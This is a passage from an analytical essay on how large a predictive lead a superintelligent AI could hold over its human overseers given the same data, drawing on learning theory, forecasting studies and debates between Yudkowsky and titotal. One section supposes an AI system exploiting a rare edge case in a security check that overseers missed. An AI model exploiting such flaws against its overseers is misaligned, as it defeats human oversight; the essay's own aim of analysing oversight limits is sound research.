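| 100 | 1 | 1 million |
| 300 | 1 | 1 |

After 30 observations, the faster learner knows the answer, while the slower one would have to guess among 125 million possibilities, so the lead is almost as large as it can be. After 300 observations, both know the answer and the lead is gone. The faster learner needs less data and time, but both can eventually learn the same thing.

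How much this matters depends on how long each observation takes. If observations arrive every second, the slower learner catches up within five minutes. If each one is a month-long experiment, the faster learner finishes in two and a half years and the slower one in 25, and that gap could easily decide a contest between them.

The reason for the slower learner's poor yield also matters. If it overlooks nine tenths of what each observation contains, a better learner can beat it. But if noise leaves only a tenth of a bit in each observation, nobody can finish much before 300. One flip in the two-coin problem, for instance, carries only about 0.0018 of a bit. Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs the claim that people overlook most of what their observations contain. (A learner with a better prior would also finish sooner, because it would have fewer bits to find.)

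### The ideal learner

Yudkowsky's ceiling is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, including hypotheses that give only probabilities, and favours the simple ones, meaning those that short programs can express. A hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a one-line program can print a number made up of a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a random thousand-digit number must contain all its digits.

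Each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's prior. The learner's probability for a sequence of data $x$ is the weighted sum of the probabilities $\nu(x)$ that the hypotheses give it:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x).$$

The argument for this is simplest when the data follow a fixed rule with no randomness. The true rule starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$ and keeps all of it, because it never makes a wrong prediction. The probability that the learner gives to the data can therefore never fall below $2^{-K}$. If the learner always predicts the bit it considers more likely, then whenever it is wrong, it had given the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the data so far falls by at least half. Given the floor of $2^{-K}$, this can happen at most $K$ times. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the learner will make at most 1,000 mistakes, however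 long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit, based on a theorem that also covers random processes.

For random processes, the natural comparison is with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Let $S_n$ be the expected squared difference between the learner's probability that the $n$-th bit is 0 and the true one. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state Solomonoff's bound on the total:

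$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} S_n \le \frac{K \ln 2}{2}.$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the learner's total expected squared error is at most about 347. Over the first million predictions, the average is at most 0.00035 per prediction, so the learner's probabilities are typically within 0.02 of the true ones.

An ideal learner therefore discovers the regularities of a simple world before long. But the theorem is of little use when data is scarce. Each squared difference is at most 1, so a total of 347 allows every one of the first 347 predictions to be as wrong as possible. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly describes the result as the justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

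$K$ must also cover the whole process that produced the data, which for a video includes the camera and the scene as well as the laws of physics. And $K$ depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds at most the length of an interpreter, which hardly matters over millions of predictions but can determine which hypothesis is favored after a few. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges that there is no agreed standard language.

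No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction. Finding the shortest program for some data requires knowing which of the shorter candidates would ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle this for every program. Vitányi and Li note that practical methods must use approximations, for example by restricting the class of models.

So the theorem shows that the smallest error the data allow is very low for long records of simple processes. It doesn't show how close a machine with finite computing power could come to that limit, or how large the overseer's error is. People who have studied a simple process for centuries may also be close to the limit.

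### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky also writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that it might need only one frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a detailed reply. He takes the claim to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity one of the most probable theories, and that one frame of an apple and one of some grass would give general relativity a decent probability.

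He accepts that the first few images would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the points near the middle of its image shift more than those near the edge, so a system could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would let it estimate an acceleration. After that, the returns diminish fast because the frames are so alike, and frame 21 adds hardly anything to the first 20. More pixels don't necessarily help either. A 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records no more about the room than a toy camera would.

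As far as the fall itself is concerned, three frames provide a single number. If the apple is at heights $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ in frames a time $\Delta t$ apart, its downward acceleration is

$$\frac{2h_2 - h_1 - h_3}{\Delta t^2}.$$

At 30 frames per second, the numerator is about 1.1 cm, which a webcam could measure to within several per cent. But every theory that predicts an acceleration of about 9.8 metres per second squared fits this measurement equally well. titotal suggests that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, that the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or that objects might have some hidden property like electric charge. Newton's theory requires an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

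The webcam also could not show that gravity weakens with the square of distance. As an apple falls one metre towards the Earth, the pull on it grows by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five under an inverse-cube law. A measurement accurate to a few per cent is too coarse to distinguish the two laws.

Two apples would be no better. Newton's law implies that they attract each other, but a video would show them falling side by side without drawing together. For apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force between them is

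$$F = \frac{G m^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.7 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons},$$

which titotal rounds to $2 \times 10^{-12}$. Each apple would accelerate towards the other at about $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ metres per second squared. (His own figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) Between the first frame and the third, it would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times as strong.

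Averaging over a vast number of videos would cancel out random gusts, but it cannot remove an error that always has the same direction. Two apples close together change the flow of air around them, and the altered flow could push them together in every video. Measuring the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory takes an experiment designed for the purpose. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish did it with balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance that twisted in response to tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

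General relativity would be even harder to deduce, because under ordinary conditions its predictions almost coincide with Newton's. The classic evidence for it was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the slight bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse. titotal ends his post by revealing that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so a system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

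Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he wrote only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration. But Solomonoff induction considers every computable hypothesis before it sees any data, so the claim is trivial unless the frames raise the theory's standing. If "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" takes 100 fewer bits to write than general relativity, it starts out about $10^{30}$ times as probable, and frames that both theories predict equally well leave that ratio unchanged. Defenders also argue that general relativity is simpler than it looks, at least to a mind that finds curved geometry natural. It might be, in a suitable language, but then its high standing would come from the language, and the frames would have contributed very little.

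A better reply is that everyday facts contained clues to relativity before anyone noticed them. Gold looks yellow because its inner electrons move so fast that relativity changes how the metal absorbs light. The Sun has shone for far too long to be burning chemical fuel, which hints that matter holds a much larger store of energy. Galileo knew that all objects fall at the same rate without air resistance, and Einstein built general relativity on that fact. He started from the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from the acceleration of the box. titotal describes the same ambiguity with the spaceship and treats it as a reason why nobody could deduce the law, whereas Einstein treated it as a clue to the law.

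These examples make it plausible that a better reasoner could have found relativity with fewer experiments than people needed, perhaps centuries earlier. It is hard to say how many fewer. The clues are easy to recognise in hindsight, but in 1700 the colour of gold was one puzzling fact among thousands. The data needed would depend on how many other theories were as simple and fitted the same clues. If there were a thousand, choosing among them would take about ten more bits, which might have to come from an instrument like Cavendish's.

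titotal is right about the apple. The three frames don't contain enough information to single out Newton's law, let alone Einstein's, so a superintelligence would have hardly any lead over a physicist who saw the same frames and nothing else. But the example has little to do with the AI systems that people worry about, which have access to much of the scientific record. titotal says that no real system would be so constrained. He also thinks that an AI with humanity's experimental results could have worked out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did. Yudkowsky agrees with him on that, and it is the kind of lead shown in the table of observations above.

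### How far up is the ceiling?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) uses research on human expertise to judge how far people are from the limits. Experts do well in fields that give them quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting and chess. In fields where feedback is rare or ambiguous, such as intelligence analysis, long experience may add little. This suggests that poor learning causes some of the error in fields with weak feedback, though some of these fields may also be inherently hard to predict.

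People also seem to have trouble keeping many things in mind at once. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations of how events will unfold usually involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, although combining many different kinds of knowledge in one model is harder than adding variables.

His main evidence on prediction comes from a tournament in which volunteers forecast political events. The best of them, the "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. The organisers scored forecasts on a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. After the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. So most participants' forecasts were much less accurate than public information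 allowed.

But the same evidence shows how little room the best forecasters may have left. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07. No score can be below zero, so on questions like those even a perfect oracle could have led them by at most 0.07. An overseer who consulted such a team would face a much smaller lead than one who relied on ordinary forecasters. (Harder questions would leave more room for a lead, provided that their answers were predictable at all.)

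Sotala also considers whether more intelligence stops helping near the top of the human range. A long-running American study followed people who had shown exceptional talent when young. About 1% of the general population held a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the study's top 1%, 7.5% of the highest quarter, and 19% of a group selected as the top one in 10,000. These figures show no sign of levelling off, but they don't show where it would begin. Talented people may also get more patents because they attend better universities or choose technical careers.

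He also argues from biology. The width of the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, the brain uses a lot of energy, and nerve signals are slow. These constraints are unrelated to how much a learner could extract from data, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped human intelligence at the point where more of it would be useless. This argument is persuasive about intelligence in general but weaker for any particular task, because the ceiling on a task can be low enough that people have already reached it, as they have in tic-tac-toe.

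Sotala concludes that unpredictability would do little in practice to limit AI. His evidence supports the weaker claim that human performance in many fields falls short of what is possible. He also expects that AI would need new experiments to make progress in some fields, including physics.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how far "effective compute" could grow. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. The paper estimates that better software could increase it by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion) before reaching its limits, and that better chip technology could add about six more.

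A factor that large need not mean a large drop in error. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 10% of a system's avoidable error. Thirteen such increases would leave $0.9^{13}$, or about a quarter, of the avoidable error. If each increase halved it instead, less than one part in 8,000 would remain. The irreducible error would stay the same in both cases. Forethought's estimate is of how much more efficient computing could become, and converting it into a lead would require knowing how quickly error falls with compute on the task in question.

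In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists six points at which a self-improving system might stop. Discussions of such limits often conflate them. At each point, some of the three kinds of error from the hospital example remain, as the last column shows.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop | Error that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments, and some predictions are intractable | Irreducible error and unavoidable estimation error |
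| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | Error from limited computing |
| Type of hardware | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Error from limited computing |
| Type of algorithm | The best neural network may fall far short of the best use of its computing | Error from limited computing |
| Training data | Records leave out much that people know but cannot put into words | Irreducible and estimation error |
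| Earlier limits | The system that starts the process may have flaws that stall it | Any of the three |

Yudkowsky's argument is about the first ceiling. Ord warns that people often assume a self-improving system would keep improving until it reached that ceiling, when it might stop well below it. The data limit caps the system's lead over its overseer, but the actual lead depends on where the system's progress stalls. If the overseer errs 30% of the time and the lowest error the data allow is 1%, the lead could be as large as 29 percentage points, but a system that stalled at 25% would lead by only five.

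## What a minimax bound does and does not prove about the lead

Both camps accept that a data limit exists but disagree about how far people are from it. A minimax bound does not settle this disagreement, because it limits performance on the hardest problem in a class, and the lead depends on the problem at hand.

### Guarantees and results

If the minimax risk for a class of problems is 10%, every method errs at least 10% of the time on some problem in the class, but different methods can fail on different problems. For example, after 100 flips of one of the two coins, no method can guarantee an error rate below about 31%. Yet on the biased coin, an observer who always answers "0.55" has a lead of 100 percentage points over one who always answers "0.50". Both observers satisfy the bound because each is always wrong about one of the coins.

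Minimax theory limits what a superintelligence could guarantee. *VC Theory Overview* explains that when labels contain no noise, any learner that picks a rule consistent with all its data comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee. A superintelligence therefore could not offer a much better guarantee than a fairly simple program. Good expectations about the rule don't improve the guarantee, because the worst case includes rules that defeat whatever a learner expects. They do help a lot in practice, where large neural networks learn from far less data than the bounds require because most of the rules they could express never come up.

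In an example from Jeon and Van Roy, a label depends either on just one of many measurements or on all of them. Intuitively, the one-measurement rule should take less data to learn. But VC dimension gives the same bound for both, because it depends only on the class of rules, not on which rule is true.

Overseers can still use minimax theory to cap the lead, but they need an upper bound on their own error rather than a lower bound. Suppose their method's error is at most 2 percentage points above the irreducible error on every problem in some class. No AI system can go below the irreducible error, so its lead on any problem in that class is at most 2 points. This cap depends entirely on how good the overseers' method is, so proving that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than 2 points would not tighten it.

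### A large lead that breaks no bound

Suppose an overseer and an AI system both want to predict a field's yield from 100 measurements of soil and weather, and both have the records of 200 past harvests. The yield is a weighted sum of the measurements plus random noise. Only 5 of the 100 measurements affect the yield, but neither the overseer nor the AI system knows which.

The overseer uses ordinary least squares, the standard method, which picks the 100 weights that fit the records best. Each weight also fits a little of the noise. In units of the noise variance, this adds $1/n$ per weight to the excess error, the part of the error above the irreducible error. With 200 records, the excess error is

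$$\frac{100}{200} = 0.5.$$

The AI system assumes that few of the measurements matter. It could fit weights to every possible set of five measurements, about 75 million sets in all, and keep the set that fits best. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls*, show how low the worst-case error can go when only $s$ of $d$ variables matter. Up to a constant factor, it is

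$$\frac{s \ln d}{n} = \frac{5 \times \ln 100}{200} \approx 0.115.$$

If the system had started with the right five measurements, its excess error would have been only 5/200, or 0.025. The rest of the excess error comes from having to find them.

| Harvests on record | Least squares | Sparse method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.385 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.0115 | 0.0385 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.00115 | 0.00385 |

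(The least-squares column measures how well the method recovers the noise-free yields of the harvests on record. For new harvests with normally distributed measurements, its excess error with 200 records is about 1.0, so the lead is larger still.)

The sparse method's excess error is less than a quarter of the overseer's in every row. Least squares would need about 870 harvests to match the sparse method with 200. But the lead cannot exceed the overseer's excess error, so it shrinks a hundredfold as the records grow from 200 to 20,000 harvests.

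The superintelligence's lead of about 0.385 is consistent with the minimax bound. For the class of all weighted sums of 100 measurements, the minimax risk is exactly 0.5, so no method beats least squares in the worst case over that class. But only five weights matter in this problem, so the bound for the whole class does not cap the lead here. Treating 0.5 as the data limit would give a cap of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and wrongly imply that no superintelligence could do better than the overseer.

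The sparse method does better on this problem because it correctly assumes that only a few of the 100 measurements matter. If all of them mattered equally, it would miss most of the pattern and could do far worse than least squares. An overseer who heard of the assumption could adopt it and close the gap with the same 200 records.

### Two Bayesian forecasters

A Bayesian learner's prior makes its assumptions explicit, so comparing two such learners shows how much a better assumption helps. Log loss is a convenient score for this comparison. A forecaster who gave probability $p$ to the actual outcome loses $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is one bit if $p$ was 50% and about ten bits if it was one in a thousand.

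Let $w$ be the weight that a learner's prior gives to the true hypothesis $\mu$. As in Solomonoff induction, the learner's probability $\xi(x)$ for a sequence of data $x$ is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is at least $w\,\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the learner's total excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* derives error bounds from this inequality, and the guarantees for Solomonoff induction come from setting $w = 2^{-K}$. If the learner is sure of the truth from the start, $w$ is 1 and the excess loss is zero. For any smaller positive weight, the total stays finite however long the sequence runs, so *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* concludes that such a learner performs well.

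Suppose the overseer gives the truth a weight of one in a million. Their total excess loss is then at most 20 bits, over any number of forecasts. No AI system can expect to do better than the true probabilities, so its expected total lead is also at most 20 bits. Averaged over a million forecasts, that is at most 0.00002 bits per forecast.

But a small average lead still allows a large lead on a single forecast. The overseer might lose the 20 bits one at a time, on 20 questions that they considered a toss-up and the AI system was sure about, or all at once, on a single event they gave a one-in-a-million chance. If that event is the failure of a safeguard, excellent forecasts afterwards are little help.

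Jeon and Van Roy prove two results that sharpen the comparison. Even an ideal learner with the right prior pays for what it learns, because its total expected excess loss exactly equals the information that the data provide about the truth. And a learner that starts from a wrong prior $q$ when the right one is $p$ loses, on average, at most

$$\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

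bits more than the ideal learner. In the example of the bag with nine fair coins out of ten, suppose one observer knows about the bag and another considers the two coins equally likely. The formula gives $0.9\log_2 1.8 + 0.1\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53 bits. That is the most that knowing about the bag can be worth on average, in total, over any number of flips.

If $q$ is zero for a hypothesis that might be true, the formula gives infinity, and the guarantee disappears.

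### When opinions merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two forecasters with different priors will often come to agree. Suppose an overseer and an AI system watch the same endless stream of data, and the overseer gives positive probability to every event that the AI system does (a condition called absolute continuity). Then, with probability 1 according to the AI system's beliefs, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the proof and some simulations.

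In one simulation, a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, while the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. This distance falls more slowly because small disagreements about the coin add up over an endless series of flips.

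(Strictly, a different theorem covers this coin. Both forecasters spread their belief over all values between 0 and 1, so neither gives exactly 65% a positive weight. In such cases the total excess loss grows with the data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations, and the average still falls to zero.)

The theorem does not limit how long agreement takes. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins whose biases came from the sceptic's prior. The average distance was still 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Agreement came slowest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had given such coins hardly any weight. An overseer who thinks the truth is possible but extremely unlikely may therefore stay behind for as long as the lead matters.

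*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the usual Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what one forecaster believes. An AI system could be certain that its overseer will come to share its forecasts, and both could still be wrong. A claim about the lead requires applying the theorem to the true process instead of the AI system. If the overseer gives that process a positive weight, the overseer's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and any lead in forecasting must vanish.

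Progress toward that point can be uneven. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| | Party A, candidate 1 | Party A, candidate 2 | Party B, candidate 3 | Party B, candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Expert 2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

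Expert 1 gives party A a 5/12 chance of winning the election, and expert 2 gives it 7/12. Then both learn that candidate 1 has won party A's primary and candidate 3 has won the other party's. Expert 1 considers candidate 1 the weaker candidate and lowers party A's chance to 1/3, while expert 2 considers candidate 1 the stronger and raises it to 2/3. The gap between them has doubled, even though both reasoned perfectly from the same news. If one of them has the better prior, new data can widen that expert's lead for a while before the gap closes.

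### When the truth is missing

Now suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is certain that it's 75%. In this example from QuantEcon, no number of flips changes either mind. Their forecasts for the next flip differ by 45 percentage points for ever, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1, its maximum. If the true figure is 75%, the forecaster who is sure of 30% loses an extra

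$$0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.70} \approx 0.62 \text{ bits}$$

on the average flip. After 1,000 flips the total lead is about 620 bits, and it keeps growing at the same rate.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge, so a better proof could not drop the condition. Real overseers are rarely as stubborn as the man who is sure of 30%, but they can easily fail to think of the right hypothesis. More data then makes them more confident in the least bad hypothesis they considered.

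Jeon and Van Roy work out what happens when a learner ignores one relevant variable. The outcome is a weighted sum of $d$ independent variables plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and on average each variable accounts for the same share of the predictable variation, which totals one unit. Their bound on the learner's excess log loss has one part that shrinks as data accumulate and another that does not:

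$$\frac{1}{2d\sigma^2}.$$

With five variables and a noise variance of 1, the lasting part of the loss is 0.1 natural units, or about 0.144 bits, per prediction. The learner cannot eliminate it, because the other four variables contain no information about the missing one. Over a million predictions the loss adds up to about 144,000 bits, compared with at most 20 bits for the overseer who gave the truth a weight of one in a million.

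An overseer therefore loses far more by ruling out the truth than by doubting it. The obvious remedy is to reserve some prior weight for other hypotheses. An overseer who reserves 1% loses at most $\log_2(1/0.99)$, or about 0.015 bits, if one of the original hypotheses is true. But the reserve helps only if it is assigned to hypotheses that make predictions. "Something else may be going on" doesn't predict anything, and nobody can list every possibility.

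### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to rule out any lead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with a simple example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time.

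David Wolpert proved a much more general version. Every learner gets 50% of the unseen cases right when its score is averaged over all possible ways of labelling a set of cases, so a superintelligence would do no better than a coin toss on that measure.

The theorem is correct, but its average assumes a world in which every labelling is equally likely, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. In such a world, a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row would be no reason to expect another. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption as the problem with the result, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

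The real world looks very different. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) test the assumption by compressing data. Random data can rarely be compressed much. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 100 bits or more is at most $2^{-99}$, or less than one in $10^{29}$. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of several real image and tabular datasets, and most sets of labels shrank so much that they could not plausibly have been random.

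They also found that the same preference for simple patterns works in very different fields. They rearranged tables of data on online clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned well enough to support useful guarantees about their accuracy on new cases, although the images had no meaningful spatial structure. So a learner with a good general preference could be ahead in many fields at once. But people also prefer simple explanations, and the theorem does not determine whose preferences fit the world better.

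Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that any learner that works from data alone must have some inductive bias, meaning a tendency to expect certain patterns before seeing them. Wolpert's theorem rules out a lead that comes from pure reasoning power with no assumptions, but it does not rule out a lead altogether. A superintelligence that learns more than its overseers from the same 200 harvests must start with better expectations, which it may well have got from other data.

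### Right on average and exactly right

The lead is a difference between average errors, and two learners can have almost the same average error even if only one of them knows the actual rule. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning the exact rule can require far more data than achieving a low average error. Suppose each case is a setting of 100 switches, and the rule is either "always answer no" or "answer yes only if every switch is off". A learner can get its average error below 1% from about 10,000 random cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Finding out which rule is true requires on the order of $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) cases, because the rules differ on only one setting of the switches.

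The difficulty remains even when both answers are common. György and colleagues also consider a rule that compares two 50-digit binary numbers. One version answers yes when the left number is larger, and the other also answers yes when the two are equal. Both versions answer yes about half the time. Only about one random pair in $10^{15}$ has equal numbers, so telling the versions apart takes roughly that many random examples.

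The general theorem covers any two rules that disagree with probability $p$ on a random case. Given fewer than $1/(2p)$ random examples, any learner has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules when that rule is true. A superintelligence restricted to the same random examples would face the same limit. It could avoid the limit with a different kind of data. With 100 switches, a teacher who knows the rule can teach it to one standard type of learner using at most 202 chosen examples, and someone who can read the program that applies the rule needs no examples.

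György and colleagues conclude that reliable reasoning requires training systems to be right on every input. They acknowledge that some of the language model failures they cite had already disappeared from newer models by 2025. Their examples all come from that year or earlier, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

The distinction between average error and error on particular cases matters to overseers when someone else chooses the cases. Suppose a security check should accept a request only if one number is larger than another, but it mistakenly accepts equal numbers too. The mistake would almost never show on random requests, but an AI system that knew the exact rule could send equal numbers every time. Its lead would be about one part in $10^{15}$ when measured by average error, but 100% on the requests it chooses.

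### What counts as the same data

The bound on the lead requires both parties to have the same data. When they don't, each has its own data limit. Write $D_O$ for the lowest error that any learner could reach with the overseer's data and $D_A$ for the lowest with the AI system's. Since $E_A \ge D_A$,

$$\text{lead} \;\le\; (E_O - D_O) + (D_O - D_A).$$

The overseer loses $E_O - D_O$ by using their own data imperfectly and $D_O - D_A$ by having worse data. For the overseer who looked at only 25 of the 100 coin flips, all 9 points of the possible lead came from having less data. An overseer who looks at all 100 and then guesses blindly errs 50% of the time instead of 31%, and all 19 extra points come from poor use of the data.

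What "the same data" means for people and an AI system is less obvious. It could mean everything in the stored record, such as the books and scientific papers that both could open. It could also mean what one person can actually read. Suppose someone reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day for 60 years. They get through

$$250 \times 60 \times 8 \times 365 \times 60 \approx 2.6 \text{ billion words}.$$

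If an AI system has learned from 10 trillion words, this dedicated reader has read about one word for every 3,800 of the system's. If excess error fell with the square root of the amount of data, as it does for the worst noisy problems, the reader's excess error would be about 60 times the system's.

That comparison is crude. It overstates the lead because most of the 10 trillion words are irrelevant to any given question, and a good reader picks the relevant ones. People also learn from sight, touch and practice. But it also understates the lead, because nobody remembers everything they have read and hardly anyone reads eight hours a day.

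Defining the overseer's data more generously doesn't make the lead smaller. If the data are only what the overseer has read, $D_O$ is high, and part of the shortfall comes from having less data. If the data are the whole stored record, $D_O$ equals $D_A$, but the overseer's error is unchanged, so the entire shortfall counts as poor use of the data. The two parts sum to $E_O - D_A$ either way. Giving people and a superintelligence access to the same library therefore doesn't show how much people learn from it.

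A third possibility is to count everything that a civilisation knows. That includes skills nobody has written down, unpublished results, and whatever the overseers keep from the AI system, such as the date of the next inspection. On questions that depend on such knowledge, $D_O$ can be lower than $D_A$, and the overseers may have the lead. But no single person holds all this knowledge either, so overseers benefit from it only if they can find the people who have it and bring them together in time.

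Earlier experience also matters, as it did with the bag of coins. Even if both parties receive the same file, a system that has studied thousands of similar files starts with better expectations about the new one.

### When the lead closes

An overseer's error falls to the limit set by the data when the data are ample for the complexity of the problem, the truth is among the overseer's hypotheses, and the computation is feasible. If the overseer also has the same data as the superintelligence, the superintelligence has no lead.

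The two-Bayesian bound gives an idea of how much data is ample. An overseer who gives the truth a weight of $w$ has an average excess loss below $\eta$ bits once the number of observations exceeds

$$\frac{\log_2(1/w)}{\eta}.$$

If it takes 1,000 bits to pick out the truth, 100,000 observations bring the average below 0.01 bits. If it takes a billion bits, as it might for a detailed model of an economy, the same accuracy needs 100 billion observations. Much of what people want to predict about an economy will never yield that many.

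Even with ample data and the right hypothesis on the list, someone has to find that hypothesis. A computer can easily search 75 million sets of five measurements. If 50 measurements out of 1,000 mattered, there would be about $10^{85}$ sets, too many for any computer to try. Faster methods avoid the search, but Raskutti and colleagues note that these methods need somewhat stronger assumptions about the measurements. Without them, the guarantee for a standard fast method in *Optimal prediction for sparse linear models* (2015) improves only with the square root of the number of observations, while the guarantee for the full search improves in direct proportion to that number.

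A life insurer that predicts next year's deaths among its customers comes close to meeting all these conditions. It has millions of records, a few variables that matter a great deal, and patterns that change slowly, so a superintelligence with the same files could improve only slightly on the insurer's tables. Overseers who must predict what a new kind of AI system will do are much worse off, because they have few earlier cases to learn from and the system may be following a plan that none of them has thought of.

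## Evidence on how close people are to the limit

No theorem gives the data limit for an election, a patient or a storm, so the evidence has to come from results. If a machine errs less than people on the same records, the data limit must be at least as low as the machine's error. Write $E_M$ for that error. Then the distance between the overseer and the limit satisfies

$$E_O - D \;\ge\; E_O - E_M.$$

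Researchers have made such comparisons in several fields, most often in forecasting.

### Betting markets against simple models

Anyone who knows something that a betting market's prices don't reflect can profit by betting on it, so the prices should be close to the best forecast people can make. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with very simple models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

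The football model used only three numbers. One was the share of games that home teams win, which is 58%. The other two were the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors had won, $R_A$ and $R_B$. The model's probability of a home win is

$$0.58 + \frac{R_A - R_B}{2}.$$

The model for games gives a home team with 12 wins out of 16 about a 70% chance of beating a team with 8. The model for films used the number of screens and of web searches for the film in the week before it opened.

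The table gives the root mean squared error of each method, which is the square root of the average squared miss.

| Task | Same guess every time | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football: winning margin, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball: chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films: natural logarithm of opening receipts | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market beat the simple model by 3% in football and by 6% for films. Goel and colleagues also tried to improve the football market's forecasts by correcting for which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. They suggest there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

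The film results show how quickly returns diminish. Measured in squared error, a model using two facts about a film achieved 98% of the market's improvement over guessing the average. But the market was still typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9, and the study doesn't show how much of that error a better forecaster could have avoided. The model may have nearly matched the market because little else was predictable, or because both missed the same things.

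### Three estimates of the room above the best forecasters

In August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that sport is a poor guide because leagues deliberately keep it unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts, for example, keep teams evenly matched. He compares Brier scores, which are the average squared errors of probability forecasts. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The sports markets improved on that by about 0.04, while professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13 on Metaculus, a forecasting website where many questions concern geopolitics.

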